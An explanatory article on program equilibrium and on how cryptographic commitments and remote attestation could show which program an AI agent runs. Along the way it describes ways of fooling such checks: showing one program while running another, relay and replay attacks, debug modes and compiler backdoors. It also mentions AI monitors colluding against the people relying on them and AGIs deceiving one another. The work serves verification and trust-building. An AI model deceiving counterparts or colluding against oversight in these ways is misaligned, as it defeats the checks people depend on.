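# Remote attestation and cryptographic commitment as evidence of what program an agent runs

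## Why would an agent need to prove which program it runs?

Remote attestation lets a computer produce signed evidence of the software it is running, which others can check from a distance. A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, such as a program, without revealing it, so that the owner cannot later change the data without being detected. Both come from computer security, where a customer who rents a cloud server may want to know that it runs the software they sent. They also matter in game theory, because some forms of cooperation work only if each side can be sure which program acts for the other, and it is easy to make a false claim about one's own program.

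The parties to such dealings are principals, meaning people, firms or agents that deploy a program to act for them and can deploy others as well. The program may be ten lines of code or a neural network with its prompt and settings. Either way, it implements a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with one another, points out that a principal might claim to run one kind of agent and use another.

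Not every principal wants to prove which program its agent runs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the researcher notes that trading firms have good reason to hide their algorithms, since one firm's gain is mostly another's loss. He contrasts them with a charity that uses an AI system to decide on its donations and publishes the code. The charity benefits from publishing if others read the code and respond to it.

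### The running game

Alice and Bob are strangers who play a game once. Without seeing the other's choice, each either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives 3 to the other (cooperates). Neither cares what the other earns. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of how individual incentives prevent a joint gain. The table shows the payoffs, Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
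|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Bob defects, she earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns her 1 more whatever Bob does, so game theorists say that defection dominates. Bob faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

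Talking beforehand does not help. Alice can promise to cooperate, but if Bob believes her, he expects to earn 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The game has no second round in which Alice could retaliate.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose now that Alice and Bob submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses a move. Oesterheld dates the first proposal of this set-up to about 1984, with several independent reinventions since. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term still used for a Nash equilibrium of this game, "program equilibrium".

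The early papers all found the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Researchers often call it CliqueBot, though "the matching program" is plainer. If Alice and Bob both submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal earns 3.

If Bob alone submits a different program, its text no longer matches Alice's, so Alice's program defects. Bob then earns 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so he loses at least 2 by switching. By symmetry, so would Alice. Defection is no longer dominant because Bob's choice of program affects Alice's move, which his choice of action never could. The matching program also guarantees the principal who submits it at least 1, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

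Cooperation is still not guaranteed. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. Cooperation can also be unwelcome. The paper focuses on AI agents meant to check one another, where mutual cooperation is collusion against the people relying on the check. In its experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when the programs could learn more about each other.

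The matching program's weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. If Alice puts a space where Bob has none, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", both programs defect and each principal gets 1, even though their intentions are identical. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program in C++ and one in Python, which defect on each other however similar their logic. The two principals could agree on a text in advance, but not if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart.

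Researchers have found two main ways around this. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs do find their proofs, and Critch showed that a search of limited length is enough. The other way is for a program to cooperate outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other and cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

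They also restate Tennenholtz's general result, a folk theorem. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the running example, that minimum is 1. Equilibria can therefore be fair or lopsided. In one, Alice always cooperates and Bob does so only 60 per cent of the time, earning her 1.8 and him 3.4. Bob could cooperate as little as a third of the time before Alice's payoff fell to the minimum.

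### Cooperation on a signal of likeness

Reading a whole program is hard, particularly when it is a neural network with billions of parameters and the reader would have to be larger still. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues therefore let each agent see a single number that measures how far apart the two policies are. Cooperation conditioned on such a signal is called similarity-based cooperation. In their simplest example, each principal picks a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each principal earns 3. Suppose Bob lowers his to 3/4. The gap is now 1/4, so his agent cooperates half the time and Alice's three quarters of the time. Bob earns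 0.5 from his own defections and 2.25 from Alice's cooperation, for a total of 2.75. A small step towards defection loses him more from Alice's reduced cooperation than it gains him. The paper also reports that neural networks can learn partial cooperation on such a signal, given the right pretraining.

### The text on display and the program that runs

Matching programs, proof searches, simulations and similarity signals all assume that what each agent sees of the other's code, or of their similarity, is accurate. In the formal models this is true by definition, because the rules of the game give Alice's program the same program that Bob submits. For similarity, the agents receive what the 2022 paper calls "credible information", perhaps from a mediator or because both can see that their policies came from the same code base.

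Duclaux and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a program sees its opponent's program exactly, and they relax it. In their extended model, a program receives only a belief about its opponent, such as one might form by questioning a system without seeing its inner workings. Bob can therefore be hard to read, but he cannot show Alice one program and play another, because her belief is still a function of the program he actually submitted.

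Outside the models, Bob can send Alice the text of the matching program but run a program that always defects. Alice's program compares the text it received with its own, finds them equal and cooperates. Bob then gets 4 and Alice gets 0, whereas Bob would have got only 3 if he had run the matching program.

It also destroys the equilibrium. Suppose each principal chooses separately which text to display and which program to run. Alice's program sees only the text Bob displays, so the program he actually runs can't affect her move. Bob therefore earns 1 more if his running program defects than if it cooperates, as in the original game. Alice can reason the same way, so both display the matching program, run programs that defect, and earn 1 each.

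More sophisticated programs have the same problem. A program may prove that the text it was given cooperates, or simulate that text faithfully, but either result describes a program that is not playing the game. Similarity signals fail in the same way if Bob can give the measuring device a copy of Alice's policy instead of his own.

Even when programs see each other's real source code, people have exploited signals that are easy to imitate. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament of programs that could read each other, in which many entrants looked for particular words in the opponent's code as a sign of good intentions. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the words and defected anyway. A better program could have caught that trick by analysing the code, but no analysis would help if the code shown were not the code being run.

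### "A true copy, and not a fake"

The gap came up in a discussion of conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why AGIs would ever fight if fighting leaves both sides worse off, and considers the optimistic view that they might be much better than people at disclosing private information and making credible promises. For example, an AGI could copy itself and let the other side inspect the copies until it was satisfied that it understood what the original had committed to do. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022).

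A reader on the forum where the essay appeared asked how an agent could verify that it had a true copy of another agent's code and not a fake. A respondent from the authors' side conceded that ignoring the practical difficulty of verification can make the case for optimism look stronger than it is. There was plenty of work on open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other, but the respondent knew of no paper that really discussed how an agent might get enough evidence that it held the other agent's actual code. The essay had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people cannot foresee. The respondent added that AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive one another, and that it was unclear whether verification or deception would have the advantage as agents grew more capable.

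That is a fair answer. The theory's theorems are sound, but they depend on an input that nothing known within the theory provides. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues judged that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications, though they pointed to cryptography and to tools for auditing hardware and software as ways to monitor what an agent's owner really runs. People developed these tools mostly for other uses, and whether they supply what the theory needs depends on three questions that are easy to confuse with one another.

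Bob's evidence must be genuine, and it must concern the program now running in the agent that Alice is dealing with. He could send her a forgery, or a valid document about something else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, gives the example of a mathematical proof that some code has a safety property, which does not assure the recipient that the agent it is talking to runs that code.

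An agent's source code is reliable evidence of its behaviour only if the code controls what the agent does. A 2019 Effective Altruism Foundation research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems describes two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing a button. Each can read the other's actual source code, but unless someone has also verified that the program's output controls which button the robot presses, the program may return "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". The agenda calls this a credibility gap. Neural networks pose a further problem, because a person can have all of a network's parameters and still be unable to say what it will do.

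Proving which program an agent runs may not bind its principal. Bob may be running the matching program, and it may really have cooperated, but he may also own ten other programs. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment, in the strategic sense, as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. Evidence about one program constrains Bob only to the extent that he has no other way to act. A commenter in the same forum thread worried that even an AGI that opened its own machine to inspection could be a modified copy of a more powerful original, and that the other side might have to track every copy, including any that were offline and set to start later.

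### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Nearly all the evidence that principals can exchange about their programs uses three tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short string computed from data by a public procedure, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. If Bob adds one space to the matching program, its hash changes completely. Alice's program can therefore compare two short hashes instead of two long texts, and the hashes are just as short when the data is a neural network of many gigabytes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another use, in which an audit of private code is tied to the code's hash, so anyone who later sees that hash knows which audit applies without seeing the code.

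A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. Bob signs with a private key he keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. If Bob signs the statement "my agent's program has the hash 9c4e", a rival who intercepts it cannot change the hash without invalidating the signature.

A nonce is a fresh random number that one side sends as a challenge and the other must include in its signed reply. If Alice sends 730418, a reply that Bob signed yesterday will not contain it. This prevents replay, which means recording a valid message and presenting it again after the facts have changed. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents to establish trust before dealing with each other, uses nonces that work once and expire after a set time.

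With the three tools, Bob can send Alice a fresh, unaltered statement, signed with his own key, that his agent runs a program with the hash of the matching program. But he can send this statement and still run the defector, because the program's text is public, so he knows its hash, and he can sign with his key and copy the nonce into his reply. The statement is then false, and Alice earns 0. Another commenter in the forum thread pointed out that a signature would help only if the agent did not control the key that made it. That requires a third party that is hard to manipulate and can see which program is actually running. In remote attestation, a processor chip serves as this third party.

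## What do a signed hash and a commitment to weights prove?

AI developers already sign hashes of their models, mostly to guard against tampering on the way to a customer. A customer who downloads a neural network receives its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in files that can total more than a terabyte. The customer can check the signed hash to confirm that these are the files the developer released. Bob could use the same tools to make claims about his agent, so Alice needs to know exactly what they prove.

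### How developers sign a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, issued a standard format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the network reads. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change.

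*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, gives practical reasons to hash the files one by one. A computer can hash many files at once, and a customer who needs only some of them can check only those. A signer can also cut a very large file into pieces and hash each piece. Hashing the manifest then gives a root hash, one short value that stands for the entire model. To verify a model, the customer checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the listed value. The check fails if any result doesn't match.

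The signer can use a long-lived private key or sign through Sigstore, a free service. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a signer who uses the service logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore records the event in a transparency log, a public list whose entries are never removed. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. Anyone can then prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying about 20 hashes, which the verifier uses to recompute the final hash. Signers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make, which would suggest that someone has taken over their account.

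OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that Google's Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically when authors upload them. Fewer people check the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators who download models to serve them still had to set up the check by hand. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists a bug, since fixed, that made the command-line tool report success even when verification had failed.

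The Coalition for Secure AI words the basic claim as "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A", where a digest is a hash. If the signature is valid, Alice knows that whoever controls identity A vouched for exactly these bytes. She does not know whether the model is any good, and she has only A's word for anything else in the signed statement. If A turns out to have lied, the Coalition for Secure AI expects people to trust A less. That may deter a company with customers to keep, but it is less likely to deter strangers who play only once, like Alice and Bob.

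Bob can also deceive Alice without signing anything himself. He can download a model that NVIDIA signed, send Alice the files with NVIDIA's valid signature, and run something else.

Signatures also depend on nobody being able to forge them, and recent news has made that a little less certain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that AI companies had told US agencies of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the discovery weakens the signatures developers put on models.

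### Same or different, but never similar

In the simplest version of similarity-based cooperation, an agent's policy is just a threshold. Suppose Bob stores his threshold in a file as a single character. The file's hash under SHA-256, a common hash function, begins 5feceb66 if the character is 0 and 6b86b273 if it is 1. The two characters differ in one bit, but the hashes differ in 14 of their first 32 bits, close to the 16 or so expected for two random strings. Cryptographers design hash functions this way because a visible relation between the hashes of similar inputs would help an attacker.

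When two hashes differ, Alice therefore cannot tell whether the files differ in one bit or in everything. Even if she could count the changed bits, she would not know how differently the agents behave. Changing the threshold from 0 to 1 turns an agent that practically never cooperates into one that always cooperates with its own kind, while a programmer can rewrite every comment in a long program without changing any of its moves.

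People who start from the same neural network can end up with different hashes. Those who run models on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that changing one compiler setting in the quantizing software was enough to change the resulting file's bytes. It changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06 per cent. If Alice and Bob each quantize the same model, their hashes may differ, in which case two matching programs that compare those hashes would defect.

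The developer's signature covers the original weights but not the quantized copy, which somebody else usually makes. That person can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a copy with a backdoor would be just as valid. To link the copy to the original, an outsider has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes. None of the 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai sampled recorded everything needed to do this. The problem is largely poor record-keeping, since they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying two missing details for four of the repositories.

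A manifest is slightly more informative than a single hash because Alice can see which of Bob's files are identical to hers. But if Bob trains the whole network for a few more steps, nearly every weight changes slightly, and so the hash of every weight file changes. An agent that cooperates based on a signal of similarity needs someone to compare the policies themselves, and hashes can at most confirm which files that person compared.

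### Committing to a hidden policy

Bob may want to commit to his policy now and reveal it later, or never. Publishing its hash would commit him to it but might not keep it secret, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. If Bob's policy is a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, Alice has only 101 values to try. For the same reason, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has warned companies against calling hashed personal data anonymous. A computer can recover a Social Security number from its hash in seconds by trying every possible number. Alice can guess even a file of several billion weights if Bob took it from a public site, because she can hash every likely candidate there.

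A commitment scheme solves this by mixing in a random value. To commit to a message m, such as the text of a policy, Bob picks a random r, computes

C = Com(m; r)

and sends Alice C. To open the commitment he sends her m and r, and she checks that they give C. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, compare this to handing over a locked box and later the key. The scheme must have two properties:

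- **Binding:** Bob cannot feasibly find two different messages m and m′, with random values r and r′, such that Com(m; r) = Com(m′; r′).
- **Hiding:** If Alice names two messages and Bob commits to one of them at random, she cannot feasibly guess which it was with a probability noticeably better than 1/2.

The usual construction is Com(m; r) = H(m, r), where H is a hash function. Alice may still have only 101 thresholds to consider, but she would have to try each with every possible r. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, calculates her chance of success, treating H as a perfectly random function with r and the hash each λ bits long. Alice learns nothing from C unless she tries the right r, so with q hashes she guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). With the same number of hashes, Bob finds two ways to open C with probability at most (q² +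 1)/2^λ. If λ = 256 and each computes 10^18 hashes, Alice's advantage over 1/2 is less than 1 in 10^59, and Bob's chance of finding two openings is less than 1 in 10^41.

These figures assume a random function, so they apply to a real hash function only to the extent that it behaves like one. Rotem notes that researchers have contrived schemes that are provably secure with a random function but insecure with any real hash function, but knows of no such failure in a scheme that anyone would naturally use.

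No two-party scheme of this kind can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If C reveals nothing about m, however long Alice computes, then some r′ must open C as a different message. Otherwise, she could rule that message out by trying every value. With unlimited computing power, Bob could find that r′ and switch messages. Designers therefore have to choose which property depends on a problem being hard to solve. Pedersen's scheme, for example, hides m perfectly, but Bob could open a commitment in two ways if he could compute discrete logarithms, which today's computers cannot do at the sizes in use. Bob's policy would stay secret for good, but Alice could rely on the commitment only while discrete logarithms remained too hard for him to compute.

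### Commit and reveal

Commitments let people act simultaneously at a distance. Damgård and Nielsen retell Manuel Blum's story about a divorcing couple who want to toss a coin for the car over the telephone. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob names a bit, and Alice opens hers. One of them gets the car if the bits are equal, and the other gets it if they differ. Bob chooses without knowing Alice's bit, and she cannot change it afterwards, so the toss is fair if either of them chooses at random.

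In the running example, Alice and Bob can each commit to a move in the game, wait until both commitments have arrived, and then open them. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the moves are fixed because the rules count the value revealed by opening each commitment as that player's move.

A party that has made a commitment may still refuse to open it. The Morning Paper's *Step by step towards creating a safe smart contract* (2017) summarises a report on a 2014 university course in which students programmed rock-paper-scissors as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the players' stakes. In some versions the players sent their moves openly, so the second player could wait to see the first move and then choose the one that beat it. Commitments prevented this, but a player who saw that he had lost could refuse to open his commitment and leave the winner unpaid.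 The solution was to require a deposit, which players lost if they missed a deadline for opening their commitments.

Defection still dominates for Alice and Bob when they seal their moves, because neither move can depend on the other. To do better than mutual defection, they must commit to policies that respond to each other.

Suppose Alice and Bob both commit to the matching program. They open their commitments, and each confirms that the other's text fits the value received earlier. Bob can still run a program that defects, just as he could when he only sent Alice the text. He then gets 4 and she gets 0, even though every cryptographic check succeeded, because he sent his move in a separate message that nothing connected to the committed text.

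Alice can find this out afterwards by running the opened program and seeing that it would have cooperated, provided it makes no random choices and she knows all its inputs. That would be useful if she could fine Bob or warn others. A trusted referee could also run both opened programs and enter their outputs as the moves, but then Alice would be relying on the referee for what she wanted the commitment to prove.

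Alice does learn that Bob chose his policy before he sent the commitment C. If she received C on Monday and Bob opens it on Friday, he cannot have written the policy on Thursday after reading hers. But Bob could commit to both a cooperator and a defector and open whichever suits him, so Alice should accept only one commitment per game. He could also send her own commitment back to her, wait for her to open it, and repeat her opening. He would then appear to have committed to the same policy independently, though he hadn't seen it when he committed. Putting the owner's name inside the committed message prevents this.

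To learn more about the running program, Alice might send Bob a nonce and ask for the hash of the nonce and the weights together. Bob cannot compute this hash in advance, so he or someone he can reach must have the whole weights file when the nonce arrives. But his agent could use other weights while that file stays on disk. To rule that out, Bob would have to prove that the agent's move was computed from the committed weights, which takes a different kind of cryptography.

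Customers who buy access to models over the internet have the same doubt, and outside auditors have to look for substituted models by studying the answers. Sharif writes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular version of a model. The draft proposes such signatures, but they would have the same weakness as Bob's signed statement if the company running the model also held the key.

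## How does remote attestation tie a program to a running machine?

In remote attestation, a processor signs the statement about Bob's program with a key that Bob does not control. Intel, AMD and other manufacturers sell such processors, which have a trusted execution environment (TEE) that isolates a program from the machine's owner. When the processor loads a program into the TEE, it records a measurement, which is a hash of the program's code and initial state. On request, it produces an attestation report, which contains the measurement and a signature from a key traceable to the manufacturer.

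Engineers designed TEEs largely for cloud customers, who supply the program themselves. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker, which the customer trusts only to keep the program running. Alice has a harder task because she did not write Bob's program and distrusts Bob, whether he rents the machine or owns it. The same attestation report can help her, but she also has to find out which program its measurement stands for.

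Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the vocabulary that most engineers now use. Bob's machine is the attester, which produces the report. A verifier checks the report, and Alice, the relying party, decides what to do based on the result. She can send Bob's report to a specialist verifier, as an employer orders a background check. Bob's machine can also get a signed result from the verifier beforehand and show it to Alice like a passport, though the result may be out of date by the time she sees it. Alternatively, Alice can verify the report herself.

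### One attestation, step by step

Suppose Bob's agent is the matching program, running in a TEE on a server that he administers, and Alice does her own checking.

The processor sets aside memory for the program and encrypts it with a key that no software can read. Bob's operating system can still start and stop the program, but it can't read or change the program's memory. Without this isolation, Bob could load the matching program, let the processor measure it, and then overwrite the instruction that returns "cooperate". The measurement would still match the program he loaded, and Alice would earn 0.

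The processor measures the program while loading it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip receives the initial memory one page at a time and updates a running hash, the launch digest LD. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

LD := Hash(LD || page || metadata)

where || means joining the data end to end, and the metadata includes the type of each page. Every new value depends on the one before, so the final digest depends on every page and on their order. Bob cannot add a last page that cancels the effect of an earlier one on the hash. If the chip skipped the measurement, its report would show only that a genuine TEE was running some program, which could be the defector.

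Once running, the program generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its isolated memory. Alice sends a nonce, 730418. The program hashes the nonce together with its public key and requests a report from the chip that includes the hash. SEV-SNP reports have a 64-byte field for such data, and Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes software that fills the field this way.

If the report contained no public key, Alice would know that the matching program was running somewhere but not that she was talking to it. Bob could pass her nonce to a machine that runs the matching program, return the genuine report, and play the game with a different program. Security researchers call this a relay attack. Without a nonce, Bob could replay a report from last month, although a key in the report would make this harder because he would also need the old program's private key.

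The chip copies the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so the program has to fill them in correctly. If the program let its administrator choose the key, Bob could supply his own and the chip would still sign the report. The measurement identifies the code that fills in these bytes, but that helps Alice only if somebody she trusts has read the code.

The chip then signs the report so that Bob cannot write a fake one himself. On SEV-SNP, the chip derives the signing key from its own secret and the versions of its firmware (the low-level software that runs it), and AMD certifies the matching public key. According to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), the hardware that produces these reports runs only firmware that AMD has signed, so Bob cannot install firmware that produces false reports.

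Now Alice checks what she has received. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists the usual checks for TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, and they are much the same for other products:

- **The certificate chain** must lead from the signing key to the manufacturer. Otherwise Alice knows only that somebody's key signed the report, and it could be Bob's.
- **The firmware version** must be recent. Otherwise Bob could keep old firmware with a known flaw and use the flaw to alter the program or steal its key.
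- **The measurement** must equal the value she expects, or any program would pass.
- **The report data** must match the hash of her nonce and the public key she has been given.

A SEV-SNP chip's signing key depends on its firmware versions, which is meant to stop old firmware from passing as new. But *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes a vulnerability that lets a cloud provider convince a third party that a program is running on secure, up-to-date firmware when it is not. Alice also needs to refresh the data she uses for checking, because Intel sets its lists of current versions and revoked certificates to expire 30 days after download.

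The verifier should also check the settings in the attestation report. Both AMD and Intel let a TEE run in a debug mode, which can expose the program's memory to the machine's administrator without changing the measurement.

If every check passes, Alice encrypts her messages to the key in the report and accepts only a move signed with that key. Without the signature requirement, Bob could let the matching program compute "cooperate" and then send "defect" himself.

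The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after Alice sent her challenge, but the chip may have measured the program weeks earlier, when the program started. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report can be much older than the signature, and that the machine's state can change immediately after signing. Alice relies on the TEE's isolation, which should prevent anyone outside it from changing the program between measurement and signing, or afterward. The program can still change itself, for instance by loading new code or a new prompt. The procedure also assumes that the signing key is secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a report with any measurement they choose.

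### What the products measure and who signs

The products differ in how much they measure and whom Alice has to trust. The table covers four TEEs for ordinary processors and one for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks.

| Product | What it isolates | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application, called an enclave | The code and data first loaded into the enclave | An Intel program on the same machine |
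| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Initial memory, plus later hashes that the virtual machine's own software adds | An Intel program on the same machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Initial memory and its layout | The security processor in the chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented server | The image file, with separate hashes for the kernel and the application | The Nitro Hypervisor, which belongs to AWS |
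| NVIDIA H100 | The GPU's memory | The GPU's firmware | The GPU, with a key that NVIDIA certifies |

SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, measures the smallest unit. To understand what an SGX measurement stands for, someone may have to read only one part of an application. A virtual machine contains an entire operating system, any part of which might interfere with the agent. Developers still mostly prefer virtual machines, because these run existing software without a rewrite.

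Intel's chips sign a report in two stages. The processor first protects the report with a code that only the same machine can check. An Intel program called the quoting enclave, which runs in an SGX enclave, checks the code and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. Intel includes the check so that the quoting enclave signs only reports made on its own machine.

Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, note that AMD's first two versions of SEV supported remote attestation only while the virtual machine was starting. That works for the customer who starts the machine, but a stranger who arrives later cannot send her own nonce. SEV-SNP can produce reports at any time, which is what Alice needs. The same survey found that TrustZone, the TEE in most phones, had no built-in remote attestation.

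With Nitro Enclaves, the company that runs the server, AWS, also signs the report. Its hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, generates and signs the report, which can include a public key and a nonce. That signature is little help to a customer who distrusts AWS, but Alice is worried about Bob. If he only rents the server, AWS is a third party with no obvious interest in their game, so a Nitro report may be as good for her as one from a chip manufacturer. It may be better if Bob would otherwise use a machine he keeps at home.

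### How the GPU's report depends on the CPU's

Attesting an agent built on a large neural network usually requires two reports. The agent's program runs on a CPU and sends the network's calculations to one or more GPUs. The GPU's report covers the chip's identity, its firmware and whether it supports confidential computing, but doesn't identify the network. Only the software on the CPU determines which weights are sent and to which GPU, so without a report on that software, the GPU's report is little evidence of what the agent runs.

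*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) shows how to link the CPU's and GPU's reports. Its research system, Omega, runs agents on SEV-SNP and the H100. The measured software on the CPU first checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. When a user sends a nonce, the software requests a CPU report that covers the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a public key. The user receives both reports and can use the GPU report's hash to confirm that the CPU software supplied that report. Without this hash, Bob could send a genuine report from a different GPU.

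Omega also covers the weights, which are usually too large to be part of the initial memory. Its measured software hashes the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights as it loads them. After each task, it produces another report that combines those hashes with hashes of the user's input and the result. If Bob's agent ran on Omega, such a report could link the move "cooperate" to his program, his neural network and the copy of Alice's program that he gave it as input. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude physical attacks.

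Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, partly because starting a separate one for an agent took about 18 seconds in tests, which is a long time if agents come and go on demand. It isolates the agents from one another inside the virtual machine and reuses the measurements of everything they share.

### From a hash back to source code

The main measurement in a TDX report is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters, according to IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024). Alice cannot recover the program from this string. She can only compare it with a value she already has, which Birkholz and colleagues call a reference value. If Bob gives her the reference value and tells her which program it belongs to, she is again relying on his word.

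With the matching program, Alice can check Bob's measurement without reading his source code. She starts her own copy on the same kind of machine with the same settings and compares her measurement with his. If they are equal, he is running the same program as she is, and she knows her own source code. But the measurement covers everything in the initial memory, so Alice and Bob also need the same system software.

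For any other program, she needs source code that someone can read and a way to derive the measurement from it. A compiler translates source code into the binary file that a computer runs. Two people who compile the same source often get different binaries, because their tools may insert the time or the name of a folder, or use different versions of a library. As with the quantized models in the previous section, one missing detail can change the hash.

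A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer specifies every input by its hash, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts, so that anyone can produce an identical binary (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). Alice can then build Bob's program, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. Full reproducibility is still unusual, and developers often use a trusted builder instead, such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the source on its own servers and signs a statement linking the source to the binary. Alice then has to trust GitHub, though that is probably easier than trusting Bob.

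Both methods assume that the compiler is trustworthy. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler can insert a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. It can also recognise its own source code and insert the malicious code into every new version of itself. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and the back door will survive even though the source of both programs contains no sign of it.

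If Alice, Bob and a dozen auditors built the matching program with such a compiler, they would all get the same binary and the same measurement, but that binary might still defect against Alice. David A. Wheeler later developed a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile that source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's binary. If the builds are reproducible and the files are identical, the suspect compiler's binary corresponds to its source, unless both compilers contain the same back door.

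Once Alice trusts the path from source to measurement, she can draw conclusions about what the program will send her. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) made this reasoning rigorous for a simplified model of a processor. In their basic example, an enclave computes the number 42 and an untrusted program carries the result to a client. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that any result the client accepts after verifying the enclave's identity must be 42, whatever the untrusted program does. A similar proof is plausible for the matching program because it is short, but much less plausible for a neural network.

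### Standards for attesting agents

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a general standard format for attestation claims, but it has no fields for AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes some. "ai-model-hash" would hold a hash of the model's weights and architecture, and "input-policy-digest" would hold a hash of the rules on what input the agent may receive. An agent that uses several models would list each one separately. The proposal also requires the TEE's trusted software, rather than the agent, to report the model's hash.

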